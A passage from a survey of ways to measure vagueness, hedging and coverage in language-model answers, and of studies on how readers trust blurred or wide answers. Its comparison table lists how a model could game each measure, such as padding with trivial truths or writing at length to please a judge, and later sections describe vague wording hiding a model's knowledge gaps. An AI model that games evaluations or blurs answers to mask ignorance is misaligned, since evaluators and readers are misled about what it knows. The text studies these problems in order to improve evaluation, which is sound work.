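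Checking what follows from an answer works well for detecting vagueness. If the background texts give Peiper's home state, the answer "Australia" is true but doesn't cover the statement about the state, while "Victoria" covers both the state and the country. The method takes a lot of computation because it compares nearly every pair of claims. With 20 claims in the answer and 60 in the texts, it makes 5,940 comparisons.

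To test the measures, Dejl and colleagues used texts that contradict each other, such as pairs of Wikipedia passages that give different answers to a question. People had already labelled whether each of 1,200 model answers used one passage, both or neither. A second dataset contained 500 facts with invented counterparts. The researchers checked how often the scores were consistent with what they knew about each answer.

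Simply asking a model gave the highest match rate, 0.85 with Llama 4. The question-and-answer method reached 0.81 with a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and its results varied far less between models. Checking claims pair by pair was the least reliable method, probably because it leaves out each claim's context.

These rates come from testing whether the measures could detect that an answer had left out one side of a contradiction. That is a larger gap than naming a country instead of a state, so the rates don't show how well the measures detect vague answers. A model asked in general terms what is missing may not notice that an answer names only the country.

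The scores also depend on the method. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, each with three web pages as background, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.83 when a model listed the gaps and 0.71 with the question-and-answer method. The second method's questions cover finer details, so it finds more gaps. Both scores count only claims that a model rated above 3.5 out of 5 for relevance, and a lower cut-off would make a short, adequate answer look incomplete. If the background texts contain a falsehood, an answer loses points for leaving it out.

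An answer could score highly on any of these measures by repeating everything in the texts. Measuring comprehensiveness is therefore useful only alongside a measure that penalises errors, and preferably also one that penalises irrelevant material.

### Counting hedging words

Hedges are much easier to count than claims, since a program needs only a list of words to find them. But the same hedge can be appropriate in one answer and evasive in another.

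Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. Each model gave a verdict and then defended it against critical questions. Two of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also scored all the defences, including their own. The researchers then used four word lists to compare the wording of weak defences with that of the rest.

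Defences whose claims gave too little reason for the conclusion contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps" than other defences (13.4 per 1,000 words, compared with 8.8). They also more often contained expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "unclear" (27.1% of defences, compared with 18.7%). Words such as "usually" and "sometimes" were equally common in both groups. "However" and similar words were slightly more common in these defences, but less common in defences that failed to deal with the questions as a whole. A writer can use "however" to back away from a claim or to answer an objection, and counting the word doesn't distinguish between these uses.

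So hedges carry some information about the quality of an argument, but they don't show whether the speaker was right to hedge. When questioned, most models narrowed their claims without abandoning them, and the scoring counted this as a weakness whether or not the question had exposed a real problem. Henselmans and colleagues also searched for open concessions, such as "you're right", but 96.7% of defences contained none. They call the difference between warranted and evasive qualification "unresolved at the lexical level".

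It is especially hard to judge whether a hedge is justified when the question is a moral dilemma, because there is no correct answer to compare the hedge with. For factual questions, we can check by asking the model the same question repeatedly. If a model asked where someone was born names the right state in half of its attempts, "he may have been born in Victoria" is a fair statement, but if it names the right state every time, the "may" is unnecessary. A list of hedging words can't replace these repeated attempts.

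A measure based on a word list can even correlate negatively with the trait it is meant to measure. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared counts of refusal phrases with people's ratings of how guarded each model was. The correlation was −0.42, so models that used more of these phrases tended to seem less guarded. Contreras concluded that the count wasn't a valid measure. Counting hedges also misses vague answers that contain no hedges.

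### Rating answers on a scale

A judge who reads the whole answer can avoid some of these mistakes. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale for hedging, based on one from Anthropic. A score of 1 means a direct argument with no caveats, opposing views or statements of uncertainty. A 3 means several caveats but a clear position, and a 5 means so many caveats that the position is hard to make out.

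Three language models graded passages on political topics with this scale, and their grades correlated at 0.61 to 0.73. The researchers didn't check these grades against human grades. On a companion scale for refusals, one model's grades correlated negatively with those of the other two, apparently because it had read the scale backwards.

The hedging scale counts opposing arguments as hedges, so an essay that gives five detailed objections to its own position scores high for hedging even though it is full of information. A judge that follows the instructions also considers only the response, so it cannot assess whether the evidence justified the caveats.

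Grice's maxims better distinguish an empty answer from an adequate one. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions from Reddit followed each of four maxims: Quantity, Quality, Relation (staying on the subject) and Manner (being clear and orderly). Two people then checked whether the model's judgments on 150 answers were correct.

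| Maxim | Judge correct, first reviewer | Judge correct, second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% |

The judge did best on Quality, but Pawar and colleagues define that maxim as whether an answer seems genuine and reliable, not whether it is true. The judge was often wrong on Quantity and Relation, which matter more for spotting vague or padded answers. Because the format is yes-or-no, a failure on Quantity could also mean either too little information or too much.

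Rating scales may be better for comparing models than for judging single answers. In Contreras's study, 151 people and three language models acting as judges rated responses from 25 models. The two groups' average ratings of how guarded each model was correlated at 0.63, although people agreed only modestly about individual responses. The judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so people were evidently judging something other than length. The models' own accounts of how guarded they were had almost no relation to people's ratings.

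More precise instructions may not solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a scale made judge models agree more with one another but not with people. High agreement between judge models is therefore weak evidence that a scale measures what readers care about.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it needs | What it catches | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
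| Factual precision | A source to check claims against | False claims | Say little, or add trivial truths |
| F1@K | A source and a value for K | False claims and very short answers | Add trivial truths until there are K |
| Total information in bits | A source and an estimate of how probable each claim was beforehand | Trivial claims | Add unusual but irrelevant details |
| Precision of vital claims | A source and labels for importance | Errors in the main point | Leave the main point out, or make it vague |
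| Coverage | Background texts or a list of expected points | Missing points, and vague ones if the judge is strict | Include everything that might be on the list |
| Count of hedging words | A list of words | Doubt expressed in standard phrases | Drop the hedges and keep the vague claims |
| Rating scale | Written instructions and a judge whom people have checked | Evasion or digression that word lists miss | Write in a way the judge favours, for example at length |

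Coverage is the only measure here that directly penalises a true answer for being less specific than the question required. It is also among the hardest to set up, because someone has to decide in advance what the answer should contain. This is easy for a question with one short answer, where a list of correct answers at several levels of detail is enough, but it is a matter of judgement for a biography.

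### What to report

Each measure misses something, so a test should separately report at least accuracy, information and open abstention. Accuracy is the share of attempted answers, or of claims in a long answer, that are correct. Information is how much content the correct answers or claims contain, measured by level of detail for short answers and by coverage or bits for long ones. Open abstention is how often the model responds with "I don't know" or an equivalent.

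Combining them too early hides differences that matter to users. Suppose models D and E each name the right state for 60 of 100 cyclists and the wrong state for four. For the other 36, model D gives only the right country, and model E answers "I don't know."

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted answers that are true | 96% | 94% |
| Right state | 60 | 60 |
| Right country only | 36 | 0 |
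| Open abstentions | 0 | 36 |

A grader who gave half a point for either the country or an abstention would score both models at 78. From the separate figures, a reader can see that D gives more information and that E flags 36 gaps that D leaves unmentioned. D would be better for sorting riders by continent, but someone who needs the state would learn from E when to look elsewhere.

Long answers also need separate measures of accuracy and informativeness. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report comprehensiveness alongside precision and F1@K, so readers can see whether a correction made an answer more accurate by removing information.

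A measure of abstention also has to count partial admissions. If D added "but I don't know which state" to its 36 broad answers, its accuracy and information would stay the same. A grader that counted only complete refusals would still record no abstentions for D, although D's answers would now reveal its gaps as clearly as E's do.

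## How readers judge vague answers

A grader with the reference answer can see that "Australia" is less specific than "Victoria", but a reader who asked because they didn't know has nothing to compare it with. Outside of tests, a vague answer can therefore hide a gap in the model's ability if readers don't notice that something is missing, or if they notice but don't give the answer less credit.

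### Biographies with the errors blurred

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested how readers respond when vague statements replace a model's false claims. They recruited 148 of their colleagues at IBM, working in 22 countries, and asked each to imagine being a journalist writing about four people, for a total of 592 tasks. The biographies of these people came from the data Min and colleagues collected for FActScore. ChatGPT had written them, and human annotators had marked an average of 14.75 of the 34 claims in each (43%) as false. Hardly any participants had heard of the people.

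Each participant saw the biographies in only one of five forms. If the false part of a sentence was the move in "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", the sentence could appear:

- unchanged
- with the false part highlighted in orange
- with the true part highlighted in blue
- with the false part cut, leaving "He studied architecture [..]"
- with the false part made vague, as in "before moving to another country in the 1950s"

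A language model wrote the vague versions, and Do and Geyer corrected them by hand, for example by changing "in New York" to "in the US". They also allowed wording such as "probably" and "it is believed", so these biographies could contain hedges as well as vague claims.

After each biography, participants rated its quality and judged whether a statement about the person was true, with a link to Wikipedia if they wanted to check. At the end, they rated the system. Except in the last column, the figures are average ratings out of 5.

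| False claims | Trust in the system | Answer is correct | Answer is complete | I understood when it might be wrong | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 | 3.26 | 78% |
| Highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 | 3.69 | 66% |
| Left plain, true claims highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 | 3.37 | 78% |
| Cut and marked "[..]" | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 | 3.12 | 86% |
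| Made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 | 2.97 | 90% |

Cutting the false claims or making them vague raised trust by 0.65 points over the unchanged biographies, and raised perceived correctness by about as much. Both effects were statistically significant. Readers of the cut and vague versions also judged more statements correctly than readers who saw the false claims highlighted, but the difference from readers of the unchanged biographies could be due to chance.

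Ratings of transparency changed less. Readers of the vague biographies felt they understood what the answers were based on about as well as readers of the unchanged ones (4.03 versus 4.04). They gave the lowest rating for understanding when the answers might be wrong, but the differences on both questions could be due to chance.

### Whether the extra trust was deserved

The closest Do and Geyer came to asking participants whether they noticed anything missing was asking them to rate completeness. Readers rated the vague biographies almost exactly as complete as the originals, even though about two-fifths of the claims in them had lost detail. They rated the biographies with visible cuts least complete, as one would expect if the marks drew attention to the gaps. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of half a point. Do and Geyer also suggest that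 readers who knew more about the subjects might have noticed the loss.

Some of the extra trust was deserved, because the vague biographies contained fewer errors. The vague claims were also not the kind of selective truths that harmed customers in the shopping task. But the trust rating covered the system's ability as well as its honesty, and the editing added nothing to ChatGPT's knowledge of these people. Vague wording can therefore mask gaps in that knowledge even when every sentence is true. A reader who concludes that the system is well informed may next ask it for the city or date that the editing removed.

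The idea of blurring came from research on organisations, which found that deliberate vagueness helps speakers keep their credibility. Do and Geyer think more trust is desirable when a system helps people work accurately, but they exclude flawed systems and high-stakes decisions. Their experiment relied on human annotators to find the false claims. An automatic checker would miss some, and readers might then place more trust in the errors that remained.

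### Narrow estimates and wide ones

Research on human advice suggests that people often mark down vague advisers. In three studies by Yaniv and Foster, participants ranked estimates by preference. The rankings fitted a model in which accuracy and informativeness each add to an estimate's appeal.

*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an example in which participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the right number was 159. Ninety per cent preferred the narrow estimate, although only the wide one contained the answer.

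This preference is more reasonable than it sounds. The midpoints of the two ranges, 145 and 175, miss the correct figure by 14 and 16, so they are about equally good as best guesses. But coming close with a narrow range suggests some knowledge, while almost anyone could have offered "50–300".

Narrowness has a price in Yaniv and Foster's model, because they measure an error against the precision the adviser claimed:

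normalised error = (true value − midpoint) ÷ width of the range

The normalised error for "140–150" is 14 ÷ 10, or 1.4. The range "144–146" has the same midpoint, but its normalised error is 14 ÷ 2, or 7, so it would lose more credit for the same miss.

The credit people give an answer can also affect whom they ask next time. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) asked participants to imagine being a senator who compares two aides' estimates with the truth and decides which aide to consult in future. In one case, the aides estimated federal spending on education at $20–40 billion and $18–20 billion, and the true figure was $22.5 billion. Yaniv and Foster's model predicted participants' preferences across such pairs.

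Readers may also give little credit for caution in single-number predictions. *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, which covers 16 studies, proposes that people often care more about being exactly right than about keeping errors small.

### What a coarse answer from a person reveals

Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002), in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, studied the person giving the answer. Forty students at the University of Haifa answered 40 questions about quantities, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. They answered each question twice, once with a narrow range (2 years for the Berlin Wall question) and once with a wide one (10 years). They then imagined they were expert witnesses testifying to a government committee, and chose which of the two answers to give.

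The students chose the narrow answer 41% of the time, and it was right in 50% of those cases. When they gave the wide answer instead, the narrow answer they held back was right 21% of the time. A listener who hears the wide answer therefore has some reason to think the speaker doesn't know the narrow one, as in Grice's holiday example.

In a second experiment, 32 other students also rated their confidence. Their confidence in the narrow answer alone predicted 81% of their choices, compared with 70% for a rule that always predicted the wide answer. They seemed to give the narrow answer when they were sure enough of it and the wide one otherwise. Students in a third experiment were paid for correct answers. When a correct narrow answer earned 5 shekels instead of 2, the confidence they required before giving one fell from 74% to 58%. The choice between a narrow and a wide answer therefore also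 depends on what the speaker stands to gain from being specific.

A vague answer is an unreliable sign of ignorance, even when it comes from a person. Across three experiments, when students had a correct specific answer, they gave it only 55% of the time. With a chatbot, readers can also be wrong to take a specific answer as a sign of knowledge, because models often give one when they have no knowledge of the subject.

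Chatbots may also use ranges differently from people. In the 1997 work, Yaniv and Foster had 44 students answer questions as if talking to a friend, choosing how precise to be. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. Another 43 students had to give ranges they were 95% sure of, but their ranges were not significantly wider and contained the truth only 43% of the time. The median student would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use a range to signal roughly how large their error might be, not to set firm limits. If so, a model that broadens its answer until it is 95% likely to be true may sound much less knowledgeable than a person who knows just as much.

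### From ranges to fluent prose

People marked down the wide estimate of UN membership, but readers of the blurred biographies trusted the system more. Differences between the settings could explain this. In the UN example, participants had one question in mind, saw both ranges side by side and knew the right answer. Readers of the biographies saw only one version and hadn't asked for any particular detail, and the vague phrases were scattered through complete sentences. The blurring also replaced false claims, which over half of the readers could have discovered because they opened the Wikipedia link.

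The findings on ranges probably apply best to short answers, where readers can spot missing detail more easily than in a page of confident prose. This is an extrapolation, since Goldsmith and colleagues tested only numerical ranges and note that verbal vagueness, such as "reddish" for "red", still needs testing.

Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can judge how informative an estimate is as soon as they hear it, but can judge its accuracy only once the truth comes out. This normally encourages advisers to be too precise. But if fluent writing makes a vague answer seem informative, its author may get immediate credit without the risk of being proved wrong later.

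### Readable answers to hardware questions

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, compared model and human answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify digital circuits. They took 363 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and assigned each to one of four models: Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1. The judges were 19 engineers with one to three years of experience. For most questions, one engineer compared the model's answer with the human answer that the questioner had accepted, and could see from labels which answer was which.

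The model's answer did not fully cover the accepted answer in 49.0% of cases, covering only part of it in 41.3% and missing it completely in 7.7%. Yet the engineers found the model's answer more readable in 58.3% of cases and the human answer more readable in 35.1%, with ties in the rest.

The study shows that readability is a poor guide to coverage, which matters most to someone who has only the model's answer. It doesn't show that readability hid the gaps, because the engineers had the accepted answer in front of them and identified the gaps themselves. The two percentages imply that between 7% and 49% of the questions had a model answer that was both incomplete and more readable. Hu and colleagues also caution that an incomplete match isn't necessarily an error, because the accepted answer may not be the only good one.

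The engineers faulted the model answers more for redundancy than for vagueness. They found redundant material in the core of 65.7% of model answers, compared with 4.4% of human ones, often because the model offered several solutions where the expert gave one. Hu and colleagues later had a language model count the separate solutions, and the four models averaged four per answer. Each solution may be specific, but a list of four possible fixes is a weaker claim about what will work than a single fix. The answer looks right if any of them works, but the reader still has to find out which one does.

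### Notes that make the gap visible

A reader would know what to look up after an answer such as "He moved abroad in the 1950s, but I'm not sure of the country or the exact year", but not after an empty one such as "he had a varied and distinguished career".

Readers of the biographies trusted the system just as much when it marked its cuts with "[..]" as when it made claims vaguer without telling them, so showing a gap needn't reduce trust. But the mark didn't noticeably improve readers' sense of when the system might be wrong. It also doesn't identify the missing detail or explain why it is missing. When Do and Geyer interviewed six people about the design beforehand, most preferred "[..]" to "[text removed due to uncertainty]" because it was less distracting.

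Do and Geyer cite two experiments from 2024 on wording closer to such a note. Wester and colleagues found that a simple refusal frustrated people more than a reply saying the model couldn't give specifics on one thing but could discuss another. Kim and colleagues found that first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced overreliance and helped people judge which answers were correct. Neither experiment tested a note attached to an already vague answer.

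Disclosure can also fail. Readers who saw the false claims highlighted had the clearest warning, but they judged only 66% of statements correctly, the lowest share of any group. They opened the Wikipedia link in 37% of tasks, compared with 58% for readers of the unchanged biographies, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps some readers relied on the highlights instead of checking. Do and Geyer suggest letting readers reveal hidden content by hovering over it, but they haven't tested this.

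A direct test would give people the same vague answer with and without a note, and then a task that depends on one of the missing details. The researchers could record whether people look the detail up, ask the model for it or carry on without it. Some of the answers should come from a model that knows almost nothing about the subject, because if the note made those answers look careful too, it would further hide the model's lack of knowledge.
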